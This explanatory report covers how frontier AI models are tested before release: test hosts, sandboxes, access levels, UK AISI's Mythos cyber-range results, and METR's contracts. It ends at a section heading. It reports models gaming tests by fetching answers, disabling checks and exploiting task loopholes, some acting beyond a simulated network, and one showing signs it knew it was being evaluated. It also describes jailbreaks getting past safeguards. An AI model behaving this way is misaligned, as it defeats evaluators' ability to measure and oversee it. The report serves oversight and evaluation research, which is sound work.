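# Pre-deployment evaluation environments for AI models: who hosts them and what authority they need

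## What a pre-deployment test environment is and what its host needs

Pre-deployment evaluation tests an AI model's abilities, behaviour and safeguards before its developer releases it to customers or the public. The developer's staff do most of this testing. Outside testers include government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's testing centre (CAISI), non-profits such as METR, and security companies such as Irregular. They look mainly for abilities that could cause large-scale harm. UK AISI, for example, prioritises chemical and biological misuse, offensive hacking, effects on people such as the manipulation of their beliefs, and systems that carry out long sequences of actions on their own.

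The evaluation environment is the set of computers, tasks, tools, network limits and security rules used for a test. Its host is the body that runs it and is responsible for it. The practice is recent. OpenAI has let outside organisations test early versions of its models since GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, and nine countries and the European Union formed an international network of testing institutes only in November 2024.

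### From the end of training to release

A developer might finish the main training run of a new model in January and hope to sell access to it in April. Over the next weeks, its engineers train the model further to follow instructions and decline harmful requests, saving versions (checkpoints) along the way. Their colleagues may well start using it at once. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release, and GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 apparently also went through a period of internal use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) says that governance of this stage appears to be absent.

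So if outsiders first see the imagined model in late March, the company may already have relied on it for two months to write code or run experiments. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that outside auditors cover internal deployment because a model can do harm without leaving the company.

In February the developer's own teams check whether the model crosses any of the company's danger thresholds, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon, and then whether the safeguards reduce the risk to a level the company accepts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, describes this two-stage process and says outsiders can check the developer's work, apply their own methods, or supply expertise the company lacks. For its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI asked outsiders only to review its method. The experiment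 involved retraining the model to bring out the worst it could do, and few organisations outside the big laboratories have the infrastructure for that.

Testers also need enough time. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. With three weeks or less, they argue, testers can run existing benchmarks and find the obvious weaknesses, but usually cannot build new tests or repeat failed ones. A longer window adds delay and gives the developer more time to change the model, so a checkpoint that testers received in March may differ a good deal from the product on sale in April.

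### The parts of the environment

A test score describes a whole configuration, and the model is only one part of it. The host first has to establish which model it has. A provider can serve the same model at lower numerical precision or with a shorter memory for context, and the loss of ability may not be obvious from an overall score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators, recommends a small trial run and a comparison with the developer's published figures. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a stricter check, in which protected hardware computes a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the audited model so that users can later confirm that their prompts go to that model.

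The tasks range from multiple-choice questions to cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for the model to attack. Tasks have to be hard enough to tell strong models apart and new to the model being tested. If the questions or answers appeared in its training data, a high score may reflect memory.

The harness is the set of prompts, tools, memory and retry rules around a model that let it work through a task of many steps. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on the company's own cyber ranges when the harness condensed earlier work and kept the relevant parts available as the task grew longer, so a tester who left that feature out would have measured weaker performance.

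The sandbox isolates the test from outside systems. This protects the outside world. It also protects the result, because models sometimes search for the answers online, disable checks that a task depends on, or find solution files left in the environment. The International Network's guide therefore advises evaluators to cut internet access unless the test needs it. In July 2026 UK AISI allowed internet access in a hacking test so that models could fetch tools as a human attacker would, and some of them acted beyond the simulated network. OpenAI (2026), reporting on that case and one at Irregular, listed what it now plans to agree with testers beforehand: scope, isolation, internet access, the handling of passwords and other credentials, monitoring, conditions for stopping, and who notifies whom when something goes wrong.

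Finally, the host needs full logs, because average scores are not enough to check a finding. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to keep every input, output and interaction with the environment, together with the model version, the provider, the settings and the exact version of the test code. If a second model grades the answers, the record should include its logs too.

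### Reduced-safeguard versions and elicitation

If a tester asks the imagined model for help with a nerve agent and it refuses, the tester learns that the refusal worked once, but not whether the model could have given useful help. A user who finds a way round the refusal (a jailbreak) will get whatever help the model can give. Testers therefore ask for a reduced-safeguard version as well as the release version. This is usually a "helpful-only" model, which the developer has trained to answer any request, including harmful ones. Testers may also ask the developer to switch off the classifiers, which are separate filters that screen the model's inputs and outputs.

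Testing a reduced-safeguard version shows what the model can do, and testing the release version shows how well its protections hold. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that, for GPT-5, organisations working on cybersecurity and biosafety tested models both with and without safety mitigations. OpenAI gives access to models without mitigations only where an evaluation needs it and under strict security, because a helpful-only model would help malicious users cause harm.

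After removing a model's safeguards, testers still need to elicit its full ability through better prompts, suitable tools, more attempts, more computing time and sometimes further training. Poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, because testers can't tell from a low score alone whether the model lacks the ability or they failed to draw it out. In a UK AISI cyber-range test that OpenAI cites, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the top of the range. Stopping at 10 million tokens would have underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation a "measurement failure" and now advises evaluators on how to get the most out of its models. This advice is useful, but it also gives the company under test some influence over the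 test's design.

Tests can also overstate what a model can do. METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 suggested that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers found that some successes came from exploiting loopholes in the tasks. Evaluators can also tune their prompts so closely to one set of questions that the score doesn't carry over to others. To prevent this, the International Network's guide recommends splitting the questions into three sets: a handful for exploration, about 70 to 80% for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30% kept unseen until the final run.

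It is harder to correct for a model that responds differently because it has noticed signs of a test. Apollo Research, a non-profit evaluator, gave GPT-5.5 questions in a setting where high scores might block its deployment. The model still answered correctly, so there was little sign of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). But its reasoning traces showed moderate or stronger signs that it knew it was being evaluated in 52% of those samples, and in none of the comparison samples. This makes it hard to know how reassuring the model's good behaviour is.

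### Where the environment can sit

During a test, the developer wants to protect the model's weights, and the evaluator wants to protect the questions. The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a developer who knew the questions could train its model to underperform on those tasks, or to behave safely only on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) criticizes most research on access for dealing with the developer's secrets and neglecting the evaluator's.

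If the test runs on the developer's own systems, the developer keeps the weights but receives the evaluator's prompts. Contracts can forbid the developer to store the prompts, but the evaluator has to trust that none are used in later training. If the model is moved into the evaluator's cloud account, the prompts stay secret and the evaluator can examine the model in depth, but the developer has to trust someone else to protect the weights, its most valuable asset. Developers rarely agree to that. In an intermediate arrangement, the tasks and tools run on the evaluator's machines while the model runs on the developer's servers, but the developer still receives the prompts.

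A classified facility protects the state's secrets. To test whether a model can help design a weapon, officials may need to ask it questions that they cannot show to a company. The Frontier Model Forum also concedes that developers may lack the data or expertise for such areas. Executive Order 14409 gives the US National Security Agency the lead on classified testing of this kind. But few people can take part in this testing, and outsiders can check very little of it.

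A secure enclave is meant to let a developer and an evaluator run a test without revealing the model's weights or the test questions to each other. It is a processor that encrypts everything in its working memory with keys that not even the machine's owner can read. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip, which uses it to sign a fingerprint of all the software it is running. Anyone can verify that fingerprint. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) presents a test procedure that uses an enclave. The developer brings the weights and the code that runs them, the evaluator brings questions and scoring code, and one of them starts the enclave. Both verify the fingerprint, upload their material and approve the code. Either may hide passages of code that contain trade secrets, provided that the hidden lines use only functions from an approved list, none of which can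 send data out. The enclave runs the test, releases the result to one or both parties, and shuts down.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, from OpenMined, the non-profit that makes the software, describes a 2024 trial that used a stand-in model and dataset. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old open model, and UK AISI hosted a biology dataset, from which the test used five rows. By November 2026, Google DeepMind had put a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, into an enclave. AVERI, a non-profit auditing institute, tested it there on unused prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI safety institute tested it on its own prompts.

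This is real progress, with some large caveats. The team judged it too much work to run Gemini on open-source components alone, so AVERI went ahead knowing it could not inspect all of the code. Google's own service also verified the signed fingerprint. The privacy guarantee assumes that the cloud provider and the chip maker will not collude against the user, and here the same company owned both the cloud provider and the model. About half of the paper's authors work at Google. The trial used a small model on a single graphics processor, whereas frontier models need clusters, and a fixed list of prompts suits an enclave far better than a hacking exercise that involves many tools and networks. Computing overhead was under 5%, so it is apparently not the obstacle. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took up the effort. CAISI is looking into the same methods under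 a research agreement that NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced in March.

### Levels of access

What a tester can conclude depends on how much access it has to the model. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that black-box access, which means sending prompts and reading answers, is not enough. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defended it as the necessary minimum because it works on any kind of model, reveals little to the auditor, and shows how the system behaves in practice. These positions are compatible. The table uses the access levels that Charnock and colleagues set out, with a last column on what a tester can claim at each level.

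| Access | What the tester can do | What a result can support |
|---|---|---|
| None before release | Use the finished product, with its filters and usage limits | Findings that come too late for the release decision |
| Black-box | Send prompts and read outputs, sometimes the model's reasoning too; in some cases query a helpful-only version | "The model can do this", once it has done it; only weak grounds for "it cannot" |
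| Grey-box | Also see the probabilities behind each word and some internal signals; train the model further on the tester's own data | A tighter estimate of ability and a firmer upper bound |
| White-box | Inspect and alter the internal workings; train with the tester's own objective; probe the safety filters directly | The best available grounds for saying that an ability or hidden behaviour is absent |

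The dispute is mainly about the asymmetry in the black-box row. One success proves that a model has an ability, but even a thousand failures don't prove that it lacks the ability, because testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Developers resist deeper access on security grounds, and the concern is reasonable, because researchers have worked out details of a model's size and architecture from word probabilities alone. Charnock and colleagues reply that developers can offer many of the deeper tools through a controlled interface or on their own premises, without handing over the weights.

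Since 2025, the debate over access has widened from the model itself to other things testers need. Charnock and colleagues count information and time as forms of access. A tester that knows what the training data contained, or how the company's internal tests turned out, can target its own tests better. Testers sometimes get only an assurance, as when OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results but did not share those results. Brundage and colleagues also ask for staff interviews, governance records and data on the use of computing power. They grade audits on four levels of assurance, and at the highest an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They say the top two levels are not yet feasible and the lowest matches the best current practice.

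### Four tests of neutrality

People on all sides call for "independent" or "neutral" testing. These terms become useful once they specify who pays the tester, who appoints it, who decides what it may publish, and who can end its access.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says that no payment depends on the result. That rules out the crudest kind of pressure, but assessors may still want to be hired again. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund instead. This would help less than it seems to if each developer still picked its own assessor, as developers do now. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and audit jobs.

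The contracts restrict what assessors can publish. In the excerpts that OpenAI has released, the assessor must submit any publication for written approval, and confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement itself. OpenAI says that it reviews for confidentiality and accuracy, and several assessors have published critical detail after such a review. But the definition of an unreleased model covers "versions and snapshots", and a helpful-only version is never released to the public. On that wording, its outputs would stay confidential even after the ordinary product launched.

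Whoever runs the machines can usually end access. A developer can close an account on its own servers. Even in a double-blind test, the party that starts the enclave keeps one privilege, the power to switch it off. The state funds UK AISI and appoints its staff, but companies can still withdraw from its tests. The institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary.

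### The authority to look and the authority to stop

The authority to test a model can come from four sources. The most common is a contract. CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, obtained access by contract in 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Private evaluators also get access by contract. An executive order can set government agencies to work within months, but it can compel a private company only by drawing on an existing law. Officials can also put an existing law to a new use, as they did with the export-control order against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Finally, a legislature can write a statute for the purpose, as Illinois did in July 2026 with SB 315. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the act will require frontier developers with annual revenue above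 $500 million to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028 and to publish summaries.

Each of these can carry either of two powers, and having one does not imply having the other. Access power gives a tester access to the model and the information and time needed to examine it. Stopping power allows its holder to keep the model off the market. A contract normally gives only access, so the tester reports and the developer decides whether to release the model. An audit law like the Illinois one opens the company's practices to inspection but does not make the company wait for a good result before releasing a model. An export-control order can halt a release, at least to some customers, even if the officials who issue it have never tested the model. Preclearance, a rule that nobody may release a model until an authority has approved it, combines the two powers, and it needs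 a host whose tests are reliable enough to justify a refusal.

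## The UK AI Security Institute: government testing by agreement

The UK AI Security Institute has more money than any other government body that tests frontier models. It has no legal power to make developers hand over their models and has always depended on their cooperation. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that AI's abilities were accelerating. Sunak announced the institute that November at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety.

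### Money, staff and place in government

The AI Security Institute says it has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In a job advertisement for a director, it put its total staff at about 200. It also has priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing power. The American testing centre, CAISI, gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the institute's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

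Mint's *AI oversight* reports that many of the institute's technical staff came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often for less pay, and that they work under strict non-disclosure agreements. Some posts also require national security vetting. These arrangements let the institute handle company and state secrets together, which few private evaluators can do, but they also mean staff can say little publicly about their findings.

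Until July 2026 the institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Andy Burnham abolished the department when he became prime minister that month, and the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, according to that office's *Machinery of Government changes*. The Cabinet Office supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports that Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, warned that civil servants leave when faced with random reorganisations. This is a real risk for the institute because its specialists could earn more elsewhere.

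The move brought the institute closer to the prime minister. In September its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, became its vice-chair and also security adviser to Burnham's new AI Taskforce, as the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced. Test findings now have a short route to the top of government. But the taskforce's remit includes using AI for economic growth, so Leung now advises a team that has reasons to keep developers happy.

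Parliament has had more trouble getting the institute's attention. On 7 September Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, wrote to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, to complain that a meeting requested in July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that the institute had then offered a date when members would be away (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The institute has no founding statute, so no act of Parliament sets out what it must report to MPs.

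### What developers have agreed to

The testing agreements do not appear to be public, so their terms have to be inferred from what ministers and companies say. In October 2025 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the institute tests models before and after deployment "in voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers". He put the total at more than 30 models since November 2023, in an answer republished by the website Parallel Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The law firm TLT (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the companies that give access before release. Google DeepMind has also signed a research memorandum with the institute that covers joint work beyond testing individual models.

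Ministers have been much less forthcoming about particular models. In January 2026 an MP pointed out that Google DeepMind had let the institute test Gemini 3 before release, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

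This policy can protect commercial secrets, such as the existence of an unreleased model, and companies may cooperate more readily if they don't expect a public announcement. But it lets a developer refuse a test without the public finding out. In their answers, ministers also left open other important terms, including how long the test window lasts, whether the institute has a right to a version with reduced safeguards, who controls publication, and how much notice a company must give before it withdraws.

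### One test from scope to publication

The institute's work on Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, illustrates how a test proceeds. Before testing starts, the institute and the developer have to agree on which version the institute will receive, for how long, with which safeguards switched off, and which dangers it will look for. The public report on Mythos Preview deals with hacking. The institute can ask for any terms, but the developer has to accept them.

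The institute then gets access to the model, which usually stays on the developer's servers. In June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was among the very few outside bodies that had been able to use Mythos and Fable before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Most of the tasks have to exist before the model arrives, because a test window of a few weeks is too short to build a good simulated network from scratch. The AI Security Institute has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023 and has made its tests harder as models improved, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It had two kinds of test ready for Mythos Preview. In capture-the-flag challenges, a standard exercise in security training, the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The cyber ranges are longer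 and require a chain of attacks.

The staff give the model tools and a token budget, and they repeat each attempt because the same model can succeed once and fail the next time. They then read the logs to check that successes were genuine and that failures were not caused by broken tools.

The developer hears the results first, ideally while there is still time to act on them. Findings about safeguards affect safety most directly, because the company can fix the weaknesses the testers found. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, says that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak (a general method for getting round a model's safety rules) rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. The testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tested.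 It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the institute's advice, because the companies were also working on the problem themselves.

If the findings are bad, the developer alone then chooses whether to add safeguards, restrict access, postpone the release or carry on.

The institute publishes its findings last, and often not at all. In this case, its report appeared after Anthropic had announced the model and limited access to selected partners, so readers can't tell from the report whether the findings influenced that decision.

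### Inspect and its sandboxes

The institute runs its tests on Inspect, a software framework that it wrote and released as open source in May 2024. An Inspect test has three main parts. The dataset holds the problems and the right answers or another definition of success. The solver controls how the model works on a problem, including its instructions, its tools, and how many attempts it gets. The scorer determines whether the model succeeded. In a capture-the-flag challenge, for instance, the dataset supplies the vulnerable system and the hidden text, the solver lets the model type commands and read the output, and the scorer checks whether the model's answer contains the hidden text.

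Inspect records every message and command in a log that staff can read afterwards. Because its parts are separate, a tester can run an old test on a new model by changing one setting, or give the same model better tools and see how much its score changes.

An AI model can only write out a command, and another program has to run it. Inspect passes these commands to a sandbox, so a destructive command damages only a disposable computer. The institute's sandboxing tools support Docker containers, which start quickly and suit small tasks; Kubernetes, which manages large numbers of containers across many machines; and Proxmox, which runs full virtual machines, each with its own operating system. Containers on one machine share the core of its operating system, so a model good enough at hacking might break out of one. Virtual machines are harder to break out of and can also imitate an office network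 more faithfully.

The institute asks separately which tools the model may use, how well the sandbox protects the host machine, and which networks the model can reach. A model in a secure virtual machine can still attack third parties if it has an open internet connection, as happened in the institute's own live-internet test in July 2026.

Anyone can use Inspect for free, and METR now runs its time-horizon tests on it. Shared software makes it easier for a second team to repeat a test, but that team also needs the tasks, and the institute keeps the sensitive ones private.

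### The joint tests of 2024

The institute ran its best-known early tests jointly with its American counterpart, then called the US AI Safety Institute. In autumn 2024 the two bodies tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and later OpenAI's o1. They examined biological knowledge, hacking, and software and AI development, and also tested Claude's built-in safeguards. Publicly known jailbreaks got past those safeguards in most cases. The o1 model solved 45% of a set of public hacking challenges, while the best earlier model in the comparison solved 35%.

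Two governments had agreed on what to test and had published their results side by side, with the consent of two competing companies. The institutes tested both models before launch but published their reports afterwards, the one on Claude in November, about four weeks after its launch, and the one on o1 in December. They also warned that their time and resources were limited, so their scores were more likely to understate what the models could do than to show the upper limit.

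### "The Last Ones"

By 2026 the tests had become far more demanding. One of them, "The Last Ones", is a cyber range that simulates a company's network. The attack takes 32 steps, from scouting the network from outside to controlling all of it, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. Each step depends on the one before, so a model that gets stuck can't be tested on the later steps.

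In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole 32-step chain, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, according to a summary in AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). It also solved 73% of the expert-level capture-the-flag challenges. No model had solved any of them before April 2025.

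In May the institute tested a newer checkpoint of the same model. It finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", a second range that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10.

The networks in these ranges were easier targets than a well-run company's network. They had no active defenders or security monitoring, according to the institute's own report, as cited in The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. A real intruder has to avoid setting off alarms, and a model that triggers many of them might not get past the first few steps. The institute had also told the model to attack and given it network access to do so. The result therefore shows what Mythos Preview can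 do when someone directs it at a weakly defended network, not how likely it is to attack on its own initiative.

### What ten attempts can support

If a test gives three successes in ten attempts, the true success rate may be higher or lower than 30%, and running the same test again might give one success or five. If each attempt is independent and has the same unknown chance of success, a 95% confidence interval gives a range of rates that fit the result. The method used to calculate the interval captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 such experiments.

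The familiar textbook formula works badly with so few attempts. After 0 successes in 10 it gives an interval of zero width, as if ten failures had proved the task impossible for the model. The Wilson interval avoids this. With p for the observed share of successes, n for the number of attempts and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 3 of 10, this comes to (0.30 + 0.19 ± 0.34) / 1.38, or about 11% to 60%. For 6 of 10, it comes to (0.60 + 0.19 ± 0.36) / 1.38, or about 31% to 83%.

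How much the width of the interval matters depends on the decision. One genuine success is enough to show that the model can take over a network like this one, and Mythos Preview had three. Even at the low end of the interval, a success rate of 11%, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer deciding whether to restrict the model therefore doesn't need to wait for a more precise figure.

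Comparisons between models are much weaker. If the two checkpoints were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the rise from 3 to 6 in a month about 37% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts). To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 30% and 60%, the institute would need about 42 attempts with each model. If every attempt used 100 million tokens, that would be 4.2 billion tokens per model for one range. These counts alone therefore don't establish that the newer checkpoint is better, but it also solved "Cooling Tower", which gives the claim some support. The same counts are no basis for ranking GPT-5.5 above or below the April version of Mythos Preview.

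Ten attempts are least useful for showing that a model is safe to release. If Mythos Preview had failed all ten, the Wilson interval for its success rate would still have extended to about 28%. A model that succeeds one time in ten will fail all ten attempts in about 35% of such tests. The average number of steps completed helps, since a model that regularly reaches step 22 is closer to the goal than one that stops at step 3, even if neither finishes. But the steps differ in difficulty, and one hard step near the end could stop a model that can do all the others.

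More attempts would reduce only the uncertainty due to chance. They would not show how the model performs against defenders or on a third network built differently from the first two. Better tools or a larger token budget might raise the rate.

The overall trend is easier to trust than any one count. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. It was not yet clear whether the pace had changed again or the two models were a one-off jump. Either possibility is awkward for a host that has to build its tests in advance, because models may outgrow them. In May, a model completed both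 of the institute's ranges.

### Access withheld

The institute had not tested Claude Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic released it to approved partners on 1 September 2026. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which follows a Financial Times report, says that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, and that similar American organisations did get access. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before.

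Anthropic did not explain its decision. Some British officials suspected, without confirmation, that the US government had asked for it, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of the Financial Times report. Anthropic had said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access in the United States and abroad. In June, US export controls had temporarily cut foreign users off from two Anthropic models.

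Later that month, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either company. It was Anthropic's second refusal within a month. Neither the institute's budget nor the quality of its staff enabled it to require access.

### The argument over a statute

The government defends voluntary testing by pointing to the institute's record. In January 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that close collaboration with the companies had allowed the institute to test more than 30 models, and that "we think this is the best way to proceed", according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). Agreement may also produce better tests, because a good test needs the developer's help with the reduced-safeguard version, the tools and the settings, and a company's engineers can choose how much help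 to give. A company under a legal duty might respond through its lawyers and supply the minimum. It may also tell a research partner about weaknesses that it would hide from a body able to block its product.

The reply is that such cooperation lasts only as long as it suits the company. On 14 September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party committee of MPs and peers, called for an AI bill. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* states that developers deal with the institute voluntarily, that the institute has no statutory power, and that British regulators can neither test AI systems before release nor block dangerous ones. The committee wants prior approval for some high-risk systems and a single independent oversight body. That body could test systems before they reach the market and withdraw risky ones, according to Ludlam, Beard and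 O'Connor (2026) in *AI & Human Rights*. It would therefore have the access power and stopping power that the institute lacks.

Ludlam and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Brabners, doubt that one body could know enough about every industry that uses AI, and point out that developers keep changing their systems after release. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that Britain has at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI, and that those that gave evidence to the committee in February said they needed more money and closer cooperation because legal powers alone would not be enough. This objection is weaker for frontier testing, where Britain already has a well-funded host. Turning the institute itself into the regulator would solve the problem of expertise but lose the informal relationship that ministers value.

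A British statute might not have secured access to Mythos 5.1. Parliament can make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic had at first limited this one to vetted American organisations, so there was no British launch for such a law to delay. And if the US government forbids a company to share a model abroad while Britain orders it to share, the company must break one country's law. A statute would do more in the ordinary case, where a developer wants British customers but would rather skip the test. It could also make refusals public, which would help even where the law could not compel access.

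The government has moved away from legislation since it took office. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, and in July 2025 a minister still said the government "will bring forward AI legislation", in an answer republished in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Narayan defended the voluntary system but declined to rule out a law on pre-deployment testing. The government's AI update of 7 September listed no frontier AI bill. A day later, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers would not support a backbencher's bill to ban superintelligent AI but were exploring narrower national security measures. The government's reply to the Joint Committee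 was due by 14 November.

The institute has since become more openly worried. In a letter to Burnham dated 29 November, it wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. It believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and set out principles for an international agreement, including independent verification of AI development. He hopes to conclude the agreement when Britain hosts the G20 summit in November 2027, though he acknowledged that the world could not wait that long to act.

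## METR and other independent evaluators: access by contract

A few private organisations also test models before release. METR measures the length of tasks a model can complete on its own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, tests what models know about viruses, and Irregular tests models' hacking abilities. Like UK AISI, these organisations need the developer's consent, but they have no government backing if a company refuses.

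METR began inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research non-profit, and became a separate organisation in 2023. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* repeats the caveat from ARC's test of GPT-4 that a reliable judgement would require experiments on the final version of the model and further training of the model by ARC itself. METR called its early work with Anthropic and OpenAI "informal" and wanted outside evaluators to have formal arrangements and commitments on access.

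### Terms of access

Access has improved since then. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that outside testers of its o3 model, including METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs (now Irregular), received early checkpoints as well as final launch candidates. For GPT-5, OpenAI let several organisations read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and shared some of its own test results. It also agreed not to keep the testers' data where a test needed this.

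Each developer still chooses which external evaluators to invite. For this reason, a SecureBio employee commenting on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* wanted the US government to require companies to give them access.

Testers sign non-disclosure agreements and may have to keep secrets from their colleagues. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers on a project know which developer's model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. Developers have some reason to insist on such secrecy. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

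The contract also governs publication. The excerpts that OpenAI has released require written approval, but they also contain some terms that help the tester. One excerpt ends the duty of secrecy after two years, except for trade secrets, and lets researchers publish non-commercial work based on the public version of a model. The tester may also disclose what a law or court order requires, if it tries to limit the disclosure and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

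When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about it (METR, 2026). The informal understanding was that the team would check for confidential material and not judge the conclusions, and METR says it changed neither its conclusions nor its tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR had published an earlier assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under the same kind of agreement.

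METR's policy on payment is stricter than OpenAI requires. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it accepts no compensation for assessing risks, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens. Donors cover its other costs. METR still depends on developers, because it can't study an unreleased model without its developer's permission.

These contracts give the tester little recourse if a company refuses access or ends it early. The tester may not even be able to explain publicly what happened, since OpenAI's terms make the agreement itself confidential. For tests that do go ahead, METR has partly addressed the secrecy by telling readers whether it thinks the material they can't see matters. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The report opens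 with a statement that the companies' redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

### The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

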